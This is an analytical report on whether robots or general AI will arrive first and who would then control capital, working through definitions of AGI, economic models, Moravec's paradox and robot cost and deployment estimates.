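# The order in which physical work and general intelligence are automated, and who controls capital as a result

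## The question and the terms it needs

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines and software. For most of its history it went furthest in factories, with looms, then assembly lines, then industrial robots. In the 2020s it has also moved quickly into office and research work, because AI systems can now write, program and prove theorems. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether machines will take over most physical and routine work before any AI matches the full range of human thinking, or whether AI will reach that level first, with robots following years or decades later.

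Whether physical work or general intelligence is automated first could affect who decides what productive machines are used for and who collects the income from them. Some people argue that a period of widespread automation without general AI would leave executives and owners in charge and make them richer, and that they would keep this position afterwards. Judging that argument requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

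### Narrow or general, physical or cognitive

A narrow system does particular tasks well but cannot apply its abilities to others, as a general system can. Physical automation means machines doing work that needs a body, such as moving, assembling, driving or repairing. Cognitive automation means software doing work that a person could do remotely through a computer. Whether a system is narrow or general is a separate question from whether its work is physical or cognitive, and familiar machines do not divide neatly into narrow robots and general software.

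Whether a system has a body does not determine how broad its abilities are. A welding arm on a car line is physical and narrow because it repeats a motion that an engineer programmed. A chess engine is cognitive and just as narrow. A driverless taxi is physical and narrow, since it can only drive, though most of the difficulty in building one lies in perception and judgement. A language-model agent (a program that uses a model trained on text to carry out many-step tasks on a computer) is cognitive and broad, since the same system can debug software and draft a contract.

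There is no good example yet of one combination, a machine that could do any manual job. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes language models that run robot arms and fly drones, and robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These are early steps, and such systems are still far from being able to do a job like plumbing.

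Physical work can also require a lot of thinking. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that walking on two legs over uneven ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a great deal of computation. The distinction between physical and cognitive work depends on where the work takes effect, and is a poor guide to how hard the work is to compute.

### What counts as general AI

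In this report, general AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Some definitions also include physical work. Korinek and Suh use both versions. Their abstract defines AGI as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform, but their introduction says "all cognitive tasks", and their baseline model concentrates on those. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explicitly includes physical tasks, as does *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), which specifies full robotics.

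Binder defines the concept mainly as an AI intelligent enough to do human work at no greater cost than people, and uses remote work as the practical test. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job can therefore also operate a robot. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra sets a much higher bar with "self-sufficient" AI, whose mines, chip plants, factories and robots would keep running and expanding if every human died.

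*The Autofac Era*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2025, uses a different kind of definition, in which AGI must have an internal source of motivation. AI that does almost all mental and physical labour would still not qualify if people had to supply its goals.

The choice of definition can determine the answer before any evidence comes in. In the timetable of *The Autofac Era*, counted from its publication, AI can do almost all mental labour by about year 3 and almost all physical labour one or two years later. The resulting era then lasts 5 to 10 years before AGI ends it. By the remote-work definition, general AI arrives around year 3, before the robots. By the all-tasks definition, it arrives in year 4 or 5, together with the robots. By the essay's own definition, it arrives after the robots, between year 9 and year 15, if the era begins once machines can do the physical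 work.

The machines are the same in all three readings, but the claim that "most physical work was automated before general AI" is false in the first, nearly empty in the second, and true for years in the third. It is nearly empty in the second because that definition requires capable robots before anything counts as AGI. Anyone who says that automation will come well before AGI should therefore specify which definition of AGI they mean.

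### Capital, ownership and control

Capital means productive assets, such as factories, robots, chips and land, and the financial claims on them, such as shares. Readers mistake it for money alone often enough that *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* includes an added note to correct this. Korinek and Suh separate capital that people can make more of (computing power, robots, power plants, factories) from capital in fixed supply (land, space, minerals, sunlight). The difference matters to anyone hoping to live off machines, because competitors can respond to high returns on robots by building more of them, but nobody can respond to high rents by making more land.

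Ownership is the legal right to an asset and its income. Control is the practical power to decide what the asset is used for. The two come apart all the time, and Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing out the income of an automated economy by how far they come apart:

- Under a universal basic income, citizens receive cash and influence the machines only by voting for governments that tax and regulate firms.
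- Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares on the citizens' behalf and can govern firms as a shareholder.
- Under what they call universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares and cast the shareholder votes themselves.
- At the far end of the scale, each citizen would own particular equipment fitted with a device to direct it, shut it down or even destroy it.

The yearly payment could be the same in every case. What differs is what a citizen could do if the payment stopped.

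Private investors face a similar problem. Someone with an index fund owns small shares of hundreds of companies and directs none of them. Beren, in a 2024 essay on whether owning capital would keep humanity in charge of an AI economy, argues that managers have far more power over a firm than its investors do. Managers know its inner workings and attend to it alone, while investors spread their attention and can mostly just prevent the worst abuses. "Executives and owners" are therefore two groups, and anyone who argues that they will be in charge together needs to say which group decides.

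### Labour share and capital share

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the fraction paid to owners of assets. In the United States, the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to the official statistics that *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses. If all other income counts as income from capital, the capital share rose from 32.2% to 41.6%.

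Labour's share of income can fall without pay falling. If the share drops from 67.8% to 58.4%, workers receive as much as before once total income has grown by a little over 16%, because 58.4% of $116.10 is the same as 67.8% of $100. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would raise average wages in the United States while lowering labour's share. It also warns that inequality would widen, since a small part of the population owns most capital, and that wages could still drop in some sectors. "Workers lose income to owners" can therefore mean either a smaller share of a growing total or a pay cut, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

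In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell uses hammers to explain why capital has not already taken a far larger share of income, given how much of it people have accumulated. A third hammer is less useful than the first two to somebody with two hands. More hammers lower what each one earns and make an hour of the carpenter's time more valuable. Economists call such inputs complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and inputs are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A hammer that swings itself would not need the carpenter, and much of the economics of automation concerns how wages change as capital becomes more like that.

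### Three possible orders

The interval is the period after either physical work or general intelligence has been widely automated and before the other has. What people do during the interval, and whose instructions they follow, depends on which was automated first.

| Order | Who supplies the remaining human work | Who gives directions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical-first: machines do most manual and routine work, and no AI is general | Managers, engineers, researchers, professionals and other office workers | People, who set the machines' tasks and handle what the machines cannot |
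| Cognitive-first: AI does most cognitive work, and people still do most physical work | Builders, miners, farm workers, repairers, carers | AI systems for much day-to-day work; who sets their goals is open |
| Nearly together: both become widespread within a year or two | Few people, mostly in roles that law, custom or customers reserve for humans | Owners and executives if AI remains a tool; otherwise unsettled |

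The cognitive-first row is the least familiar. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes it in stages. Today people and specialised robots share physical work, and people ultimately direct it. Next, AI directs human manual workers, who might wear phones or other sensors so that it can follow their work and advise them in real time. AI-directed robots replace those workers later. Until then manual work is the bottleneck, meaning a task without which output cannot keep growing, however much there is of everything else. *The benevolence of the butcher* notes an irony of a world with AGI and no robots, which is that people stay necessary because somebody has to produce the food, minerals and steel, so automation might end by sending them back to the fields and mines.

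However, "gives directions" can mean either assigning tasks or choosing the goals they serve. Software that tells a warehouse worker which shelf to visit next assigns tasks, but it doesn't decide whether there should be a warehouse. *The Autofac Era* describes hypothetical companies in which AI does nearly everything while one to three people steer. In such a company, AI could give almost all the instructions while people still chose the goals, at least formally.

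The length of the interval between automating cognitive and physical work matters as much as the order, because a head start of eighty years gives an owner a very different advantage from a head start of one. *The Autofac Era* allows for an interval of one or two years, or none. In a worked example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), cognitive work becomes fully automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, with labour keeping roughly half of national income in between. That example rests on assumed computing costs and is not a forecast.

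### The control argument

With these terms in place, the argument that owners and executives would stay in charge comes to four premises.

1. Machines take over much work, physical work included, before any AI is general.
2. Directing those machines still takes people, so the people who run or own firms decide what the machines do.
3. Workers lose bargaining power and income to owners.
4. The position gained in this way lasts once AI is general.

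This argument is a reconstruction, and *The Autofac Era* comes closest to stating it explicitly in print. It predicts that without AGI, powerful AI remains a tool, people keep "at least nominal control", existing power structures stay mostly in place, and income inequality rises steeply even as everyone gets richer. But it expects mental work to be automated first, and it satisfies premise 1 only through its unusual definition of AGI. It also does not assert premise 4. Instead, it predicts that AGI will end the era and begin a much more dangerous one, in which AI may not care about humans.

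The individual premises have other defenders. For premise 2, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that control in a world with advanced AI would rest "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", and that a growing part of human jobs would consist of controlling AI. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* gives an economist's version of premise 3, in which workers without ownership stakes end up as serfs of the robots' owners. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine support premises 3 and 4 in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect AI to replace firms' employees from the entry level upwards and warn that today's power structures may then become permanent. Christiano made an earlier case for premise 4 in *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014). If owners can determine the values of their machines,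 he argues, a person with 1% of the world's resources owns about 1% of its machine intelligences, captures about 1% of the new ones, and so keeps the same share over time.

These authors do not jointly support the whole argument. Drago and Laine expect white-collar work to be automated first, and The Intelligence Curse puts robotics farther away than AGI, which contradicts premise 1 on the ordinary definition. Some also consider a different contest from the one in premise 3, which is between owners and workers. Christiano compares one owner of resources with another. Beren asks whether humans keep power over AI systems, which they could do even if most people no longer controlled anything.

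Because the argument needs every premise, moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave premise 1 an 80% chance, and each later premise an 80% chance if the earlier ones held, would give all four together about a 41% chance. The conclusion could still be true if a premise were false, since owners might gain just as much in a cognitive-first order, but supporting it that way would take a different argument.

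The report first examines premise 1 in three steps: the technical reasons to expect either order, measurements of how far each kind of automation has progressed, and an estimate of the gap between general AI and general-purpose robots. It then uses two sections of economic modelling to test the income half of premise 3. It tests premise 2 in the section on who directs a firm when machines do most of its work, and the bargaining half of premise 3 in the section on the power that workers and governments keep. Premise 4 comes after these, in the section on whether early ownership would last, because it assumes that somebody has gained a position worth keeping.

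## Why physical or narrow automation might come first, and why it might not

Premise 1 of the control argument is that machines take over much work, including physical work, before any AI is general. Industrial history gives this some support. General Motors introduced the first industrial robot in the 1960s, about six decades before chatbots could draft a usable letter. The robot didn't need general intelligence because engineers had worked out beforehand how to arrange the factory around it.

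### Fitting the work to the machine

*Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conventional factory robot as repeating a scripted motion inside a fenced cell, where each part has to arrive in the same position every time. The robot cannot detect a misplaced part or a person who has walked into its path. Building the cells, connecting them to conveyors and testing a new line can cost four to six times as much as the robots. Carmakers pay this because they make the same thing in huge numbers, and a line can earn back its cost in under two years.

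People were reorganising work to suit machines long before there were robots. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) compares two ways of making a plough. Two artisans in a workshop needed 118 hours of labour and 11 operations, while a mechanised factory split the job into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed 3.75 hours. Once a job consists of small repeated steps, engineers can automate them one at a time. More recently, Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, avoided much of the difficulty of robot navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor.

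Frey and Osborne conclude in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that manual automation has depended on people finding clever ways to restructure the work. Electric street lights, for example, eliminated the lamplighter's job without anyone having to build a robot that could carry a ladder from lamp to lamp.

Redesigning a workplace for machines works best where one owner controls the place and can spread the cost over a large volume of work. In *Rise of the Robots*, a late-1990s article, Moravec describes earlier factory vehicles that followed wires under the concrete. The wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install and fixed the routes, so the vehicles made sense only in large and exceptionally stable factories. A plumber works in a different bathroom every day, and no customer will rebuild a bathroom to suit a robot. Builders can move some construction into factories by prefabricating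 parts of a house, but they cannot do the same with repairs. Redesign is therefore a good reason to expect early automation of repetitive work in purpose-built places, but not of most other manual work.

### Remote operators and collections of narrow systems

Where nobody can simplify a robot's surroundings, a remote operator can take over when it gets stuck. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026), a short piece from a think tank that expects robots to displace human labour quickly, argues that this lets robots start real jobs before their AI can handle every situation, and that the AI then learns from what the operator did.

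How much labour remote operation saves depends on how often the robots need help. It saves none if each robot needs a full-time operator. If each needs help 5% of the time, one operator could in principle cover 20 robots, though fewer in practice because several may need help at once. Operating robots through a computer is also cognitive work, so an AI that could do remote jobs in general could take it over, provided it reacted fast enough. Remote operation can therefore bring physical automation forward, but general AI might later replace the remaining operators.

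RethinkX also argues that many narrow systems together could do most work without any of them being general. Its examples of superhuman performance include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that play chess and Go. These are all software, and none of them does physical work.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had worked out a fuller version of the idea under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals, and proposed looking instead at what AI developers produce, which is services that perform tasks. Developing new services can itself become a service, so AI services can take over more tasks step by step until little human work is left.

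This supports premise 1 less than it seems to. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in his model as "general" has in AGI. He avoided the term "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent. A complete set of services would do all the cognitive work people do, so it would count as general AI on the definition used here. Automation could come before general AI only while the set was incomplete. Drexler's model gives a better reason to doubt that one AI agent must end up running everything, which matters more for premise 2.

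### The forecasts of the 2010s

Much of the debate about automation in the 2010s went back to Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and described all 702 occupations in the study by nine variables from a US government database, such as finger dexterity, cramped work space, originality and persuasion. They then trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 could be automated. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

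The classifier scored almost 0.9 at reproducing held-back labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels fit the nine variables consistently, but they could still be wrong. A later critique, *Methodological implications of using machine learning to estimate*, finds the method too weak to give reliable results.

The forecast included both physical and office work in the first wave of automation, which would cover transport, production and office support. A slowdown would follow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, and creative and social work would be automated last. Heavy-truck drivers scored 0.79, carpenters 0.72 and plumbers 0.35. Mathematicians scored 0.047, application software developers 0.042 and writers 0.038.

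Much of that ranking now looks backwards. AI systems write software and prove new theorems, while no robot can do a carpenter's whole job. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, attributes the error to an assumption that programmers must write rules for every contingency. This is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne, who began from that assumption but went on to argue that machine learning was removing the need for such rules wherever data was plentiful. They even suggested that databases of code might one day let algorithms write programs to a person's specification.

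They wrongly listed originality among the remaining obstacles to automation, reasoning that nobody could define valuable novelty precisely enough to program it. Language models learned from examples, without such a definition.

Another complaint is that the jobs didn't disappear. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from a US technology-policy think tank, pointed to weak productivity growth since 2013 and remarked that an image generator cannot create a robot that lays carpet. But Frey and Osborne had estimated what might become technically possible in "perhaps a decade or two", and did not forecast actual job losses. ITIF also doubted that AI was close to doing much cognitive work. That doubt, published two months before ChatGPT came out, has held up less well than its doubt about laying carpet.

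Frey and Osborne revised their view after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. In the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*, Frey gives a new rule of thumb that AI can potentially automate any task people can do remotely. This is close to a forecast that cognitive work will be automated first. They still underestimated the pace, because they suggested in their reappraisal that language models might already be near their limits.

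### Moravec's paradox

The forecasts missed a pattern commonly called Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those abilities so far that they feel effortless. Abstract thought is recent, and people are bad at it. In his example, a person doing arithmetic uses hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes to do what a few hundred, suitably wired, could do in milliseconds.

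Moravec nevertheless forecast that physical work would be automated first. He expected robots with the minds of lizards to do simple chores by 2010, followed by robots with the abilities of mice and then monkeys. Humanlike reasoning would come last, by 2040. He thought a lack of computing power was holding robots back. The human retina detects edges and motion about 10 million times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is some 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuitry, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. He thought a billion would be enough for a robot to find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings.

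Moravec also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked particular human skills once their computers matched the whole brain. Robotics is roughly at that point now. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres. If robots still cannot do plumbing, computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

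The same figures cast doubt on the worked example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, in which physical work becomes automatable some eighty years after cognitive work. The example assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations, or about 2.8 × 10^17 a second. That is 28 to 2,800 times Erdil's estimate for a whole brain, even though brains can do physical work such as plumbing. If Erdil's figures replace this assumption and everything else stays the same, physical work becomes automatable between years 52 and 75 instead of around year 92.

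Erdil also revises the evolutionary explanation. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, and the connections of a brain perhaps 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have stored finished skills in the genes. It must have shaped the brain's structure and learning methods. It would have done so most thoroughly for abilities that are old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Communication is also old, but being good at it helped an animal little while others of its species were bad at it. AI can make up for worse learning methods with more data, so Erdil expected early automation of abilities that evolution did little to improve and for which data is plentiful.

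Erdil's December 2024 forecast had mathematics, research and software being automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery. It did not include teaching and pharmacy among the later jobs because, although they are usually done in person, they require little dexterity. Chatbots could already write code by then, so the software part of the forecast was easy. The prediction about research was bolder, because an influential study had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would be less affected by language models. That prediction has held up well so far, at least in mathematics.

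Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers talk about tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, or the reverse. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring an image's brightness, and others that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups would make it look as if there were a pattern.

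This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all tasks, but a weaker one to the comparison that premise 1 needs, which covers only jobs that people already do for pay. Narayanan also doubted that AI could replace experts in open-ended fields like scientific research, and AI's recent results in mathematics count against that. But robot dexterity could improve suddenly, as computer vision did in his example. Vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until its performance jumped around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s.

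### Data, copying and mistakes

Physical work might be automated later because there is less data to train on. People have spent decades putting text and code online, where AI developers can collect it, but there is no comparable record of things like how hard a mechanic pushes on a wrench. Roboticists have had to make their own data, which is slow. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a 2015 project in which 700 hours of attempts taught a robot to grasp objects with 80% accuracy. Another project released about 3,000 hours of data a year later. By comparison, a person has lived for about 263,000 hours by the age of 30.

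The shortage of robot training data is a strong explanation for why robots are late, but it is weak evidence about how long they will stay late, because the shortage need not last. A hundred robots working eight hours a day for 250 days would record 200,000 hours of data. However, data from one warehouse is of little use for training a robot to work in kitchens, and somebody has to pay for the robots before their work is good enough to cover their cost.

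Software also has the advantage that it can be copied. A company can offer a new model to everyone with a computer as soon as it is ready, but each robot needs materials, assembly, delivery and repair. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, fitting a picking arm into a warehouse line could cost $90,000 to $180,000, after the customer has spent months deciding. Yet a robot's skills are also software, so a manufacturer could send a newly learned skill to every robot of the same design overnight. The cost of robot hardware therefore slows the spread of physical automation more than its invention.

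Osborne told the Oxford Martin School that people cannot accept errors from machines that move around in the physical world. In a warehouse, for example, suppose a robot arm attempts 600 picks and fails at 1% of them. If a person has to sort out 40% of the failures and each stoppage lasts six minutes, the line loses over 14 minutes. The 40% and six-minute figures come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, for early picking robots. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the line would lose about nine seconds, but the developers found raising the success rate from 99% to 99.99% almost as hard as everything before it.

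People can catch software mistakes before they cause harm by reading a chatbot's draft or testing code before using it. This advantage over physical work shrinks when software agents act on their own, since they can delete files or send money. Some physical mistakes are also easy to fix, such as dropping a towel. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, points out that a humanoid robot is much lighter and slower than a car, so an unfamiliar situation need not be dangerous.

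### How current robot models work

Many current robot models have two parts that run at different speeds. The slower part is a vision-language model, a language model with an added component for processing images. It takes in the camera's view and an instruction such as "put the cups in the dishwasher", and works out what to do next, perhaps a few times a second. A smaller, faster network combines that result with the latest images and the joint positions, and sends commands to the motors tens or hundreds of times a second.

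The robot needs the fast loop to react to objects as they move. A cup that slips falls about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and more than a metre in half a second, so a model that updated its plan twice a second would be too slow to catch it. Some designs use a single network that produces a short burst of movements at a time.

The slow part learns mostly from text and images on the internet, before it is used with a robot. The fast part needs examples of movement. Some come from people who operate robots remotely while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Developers also let a virtual copy of the robot practise by trial and error in a simulator, which Sexton says has sped up learning dramatically. But simulated physics does not quite match real physics, so a movement that works in the simulator may fail on a real object. Videos of people working are plentiful, but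 they don't show how hard people grip things.

This design weakens the case that physical work will be automated first, because the robots that might one day work in ordinary homes and on building sites rely on broad models that came out of cognitive automation. Their makers still have to solve fast control and, on some accounts, build better hands.

### Driverless cars

The driverless taxi is evidence for premise 1, because it automates a narrow, physical job that many people do for a living. But driving is unusual physical work. A car mainly has to avoid touching things, so it needs no hands, and it uses roads built with standard lanes and signs. Developers could also collect data more easily, because a car can record both what is on the road and how its driver steers.

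Driverless cars took decades to go from demonstration to commercial service. Moravec mentions an experimental vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995, using a laptop to drive itself more than 95% of the time. In 2023, Frey and Osborne still described driverless vehicles as confined to places like harbours, mines and warehouses. In 2025, Sexton listed Waymo taxi services in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. He attributes the difficulty to erratic drivers, extreme weather and other conditions that are unusual on any one trip but not over a car's lifetime. If the last part of other manual jobs is equally slow to automate, physical automation could start before the automation of general intelligence and finish after it.

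### What language models change

Language models refute the idea that routine work would be automated first and original thinking last. They also count against the expectation that machines would become general only as people slowly added separate systems. One model can translate, program and do mathematics without a team building a product for each. Drexler's later essay, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That fits products that combine a language model with other tools, but the language model itself is already far from narrow.

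These points do not refute the claim that automation can go a long way without general AI. Automation has already gone far in programming, though no AI yet does essentially all the cognitive work people do. So the half of premise 1 that says automation will come before any AI is general may well hold, mostly for office work.

It is harder to argue that the forecasts about physical work were wrong only about timing. Progress on the last cognitive tasks would have to stall for years while robots kept improving and spread well beyond factories and roads. This is possible, because companies could keep collecting data from robots during the stall, but the robots would have to improve without much further help from better reasoning models. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) described the alternative, in which computers soon automated most of our information needs but construction, repair,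 cleaning and transport remained in human hands. Of those four, only transport has clearly begun to be automated.

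## How to measure how far physical and cognitive automation have got

Which kind of automation looks further ahead in late 2026 depends partly on what one counts. Claims about robots can refer to any of four things, and the numbers differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

- work that a machine can do in some setting, including one that engineers have built around it
- work that it can do in ordinary settings, such as a busy warehouse, a street or a home
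- work that it can do for less than a person costs
- work that machines are doing now

A demonstration shows only that a machine can do something in some setting. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. It could not stop, and crashed into the padded barrier beyond the finish line. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds, according to Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*. This is very fast progress, but few jobs consist of running down an empty track.

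### An index of what robots can do

*What work can robots do?* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, quantifies robots' abilities and costs across the American economy. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the researchers analysed about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations and weighted them by working time and employment. They defined a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes driverless cars.

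The index has four levels. No current robot can do tasks at the lowest level in any setting. Robots can do second-level tasks only in places designed for them, such as an assembly line. They can do third-level tasks in fairly orderly places that people also use, such as a warehouse, and top-level tasks where conditions change unpredictably, as they do on a street.

According to *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026), an investor's survey of the field, physical tasks take up 46% of American working time. Robots can do 74% of that work in at least one kind of setting, which comes to 34% of all working time. About two-thirds of that 34% is in spaces built for robots, which leaves roughly 11% of all working time in warehouses, streets and other ordinary places. Driving and warehouse jobs score high. Nursing and general repair score low even in highly controlled environments, which fits Erdil's expectation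 that plumbing and car repair would be automated late.

The other 12% of working time is physical work that no robot can do in any setting. By Anthropic's estimate, the amount of physical work beyond the reach of robots has been shrinking by about 2% a year. At that rate, halving the 12% would take about 34 years. If the same rate held in the past, robots could already do nearly 30% of today's physical work in the mid-1970s, when hardly any workplace had one. A measure of what robots can do in some setting can therefore be high for decades while very little work is automated.

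Claude rated the tasks. The Japanese translator 中村 (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that Claude also helped estimate how long the tasks take and what automating them would cost, and that it sometimes inferred what robots can do from examples of similar work. Nobody measured the 34% on a shop floor. Frey and Osborne's hand-labelled occupations had a similar weakness. Claude may also overestimate what robots can do, because robot makers publish their successes more readily than their failures, and language models learn from published text. Comparing a sample of Claude's ratings with those of people who install robots would be a useful check.

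### When a robot costs less than a person

Anthropic found that robots are cheaper than people for tasks that make up only 0.3% of working time. Robots can do, at least somewhere, tasks that make up 34% of working time, so they are cheaper for about one in every 113 hours of work they can do. News reports often compare the 0.3% with the three-quarters of physical tasks that robots can do, which exaggerates the gap because three-quarters is a share of physical work, not all work.

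The estimates compare the yearly cost of employing one person with the yearly cost of getting the same amount of work from robots, including installation, upkeep, power and human supervision. Robots can do 97% of the tasks in packing, which is one of the occupations where they compete with people on cost. Robots have also welded cars for decades, and one with cameras can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. 최 estimates that automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

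### Testing the 40-year figure

Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, it will take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10% of tasks. Costs would have to fall by about 70% to reach that point. The calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed.

The arithmetic works. After *n* years of 3% falls, a robot costs 0.97^*n* times what it costs today, and 0.97^40 is about 0.30. But the answer depends heavily on the rate:

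| Yearly fall in cost | Years to halve | Years to fall by 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (past price trend) | 23 | 40 |
| 8% | 8 | 14 |
| 12% | 5 | 9 |
| 20% | 3 | 5 |

Palihapitiya reports that in Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times faster than in the past and reach the level needed for the 10% share around 2040. If costs fell by a steady 12% a year, they would get there by about 2036, so the 2040 date implies an average decline closer to 8%.

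There is good reason to think that 3% is too slow, because it measures the price of robots, while buyers care about the cost of getting the work done. A robot that works faster or needs less help becomes cheaper per task even if its price never changes. Suppose prices fall 3% a year while each robot gets through 10% more work. The cost per task then falls by almost 12% a year, and the wait drops from 40 years to fewer than ten. Rising wages would also shorten the wait. If wages rose 1% a year, measured in the same money as robot prices, it would be about 30 years even if the robots didn't improve.

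When the price of a robot falls, the total cost of putting it to work falls by a smaller percentage. If the surrounding cell and its installation cost five times as much as the robot, as they can in conventional factories, halving the robot's price saves only about 8% of the total. Robots that fit into existing workplaces would avoid much of this expense, but they still have trouble with unfamiliar conditions.

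The 40-year figure is therefore a reasonable estimate if AI does little for robots, and a poor forecast otherwise. Later editions of the index could show which case applies. 최 reports that a further 20% fall in prices would raise the cost-competitive share only from 0.3% to 0.8%. On the past trend, prices would take until about early 2034 to fall that far. If the share instead reaches 0.8% by late 2027, costs are falling by roughly 20% a year.

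### Why a robot hour costs $2 or $35

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost differ even more than the forecasts do. Most of the difference comes from how many hours a year the robot works and which costs the estimate includes.

Suppose, using round numbers, that a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year. The owner pays $30,000 a year however much the robot works, so the cost per hour falls as it works more hours. The last column of the table assumes that two robots do as much work as one person, which is JPMorgan's estimate for current humanoids.

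| Hours worked a year | Cost per robot hour | Cost of one worker-hour of output, at two robots per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30 | $60 |
| 2,000 (one shift) | $15 | $30 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $7.50 | $15 |

Supervision would add to these costs. If one person paid $30 an hour watches four robots, each robot hour costs another $7.50, which doubles the lowest figure in the middle column.

*Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary co-written with the venture capitalist Navin Chaddha, sets out competing estimates of a robot's hourly cost. The consultancy Roland Berger estimates $2, which covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself. Without its purchase price, the example robot above would cost $2.50 an hour at 4,000 hours a year. The investment bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12. Reports on early industrial deployments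 give more than $35, which the example robot would also cost, with its purchase price included, if it worked fewer than about 860 hours a year. Estimates for a single robot can therefore span this whole range with no change in its price or abilities, depending on which costs are counted and how many hours it works.

Investors and companies raising money from them benefit from low cost estimates, so a robot maker's own estimate is more informative when it is high. Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, expects its next robot to cost roughly $400,000 over a five-year life, according to a filing ahead of its stock-market merger. That is $40 an hour if the robot works one shift a day, or $20 if it works two. Agility compares this with $30 an hour for a worker, all costs included. If one robot replaces one worker, it is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours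 a year. If customers needed two robots to replace one worker, each would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours every day.

### Robots in use

Most robots at work are conventional industrial ones. Asséo reports that China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 59% of the world total, which implies about 600,000 installations worldwide. Humanoids are rare by comparison. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at full speed the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which implies that fewer than about 8,200 were sold.

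A production line may also produce less than its design capacity. Even if Tesla built a million humanoids in a year, and each worked two shifts a day at half a person's pace, together they would do the work of about a million people, which is well under 1% of the American workforce.

Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as much as 33 full-time employees work in a year. In 2025 the company had sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million. Investors are funding Agility's deployments at a loss, so the presence of its robots at a site is weak evidence that they cost less than people.

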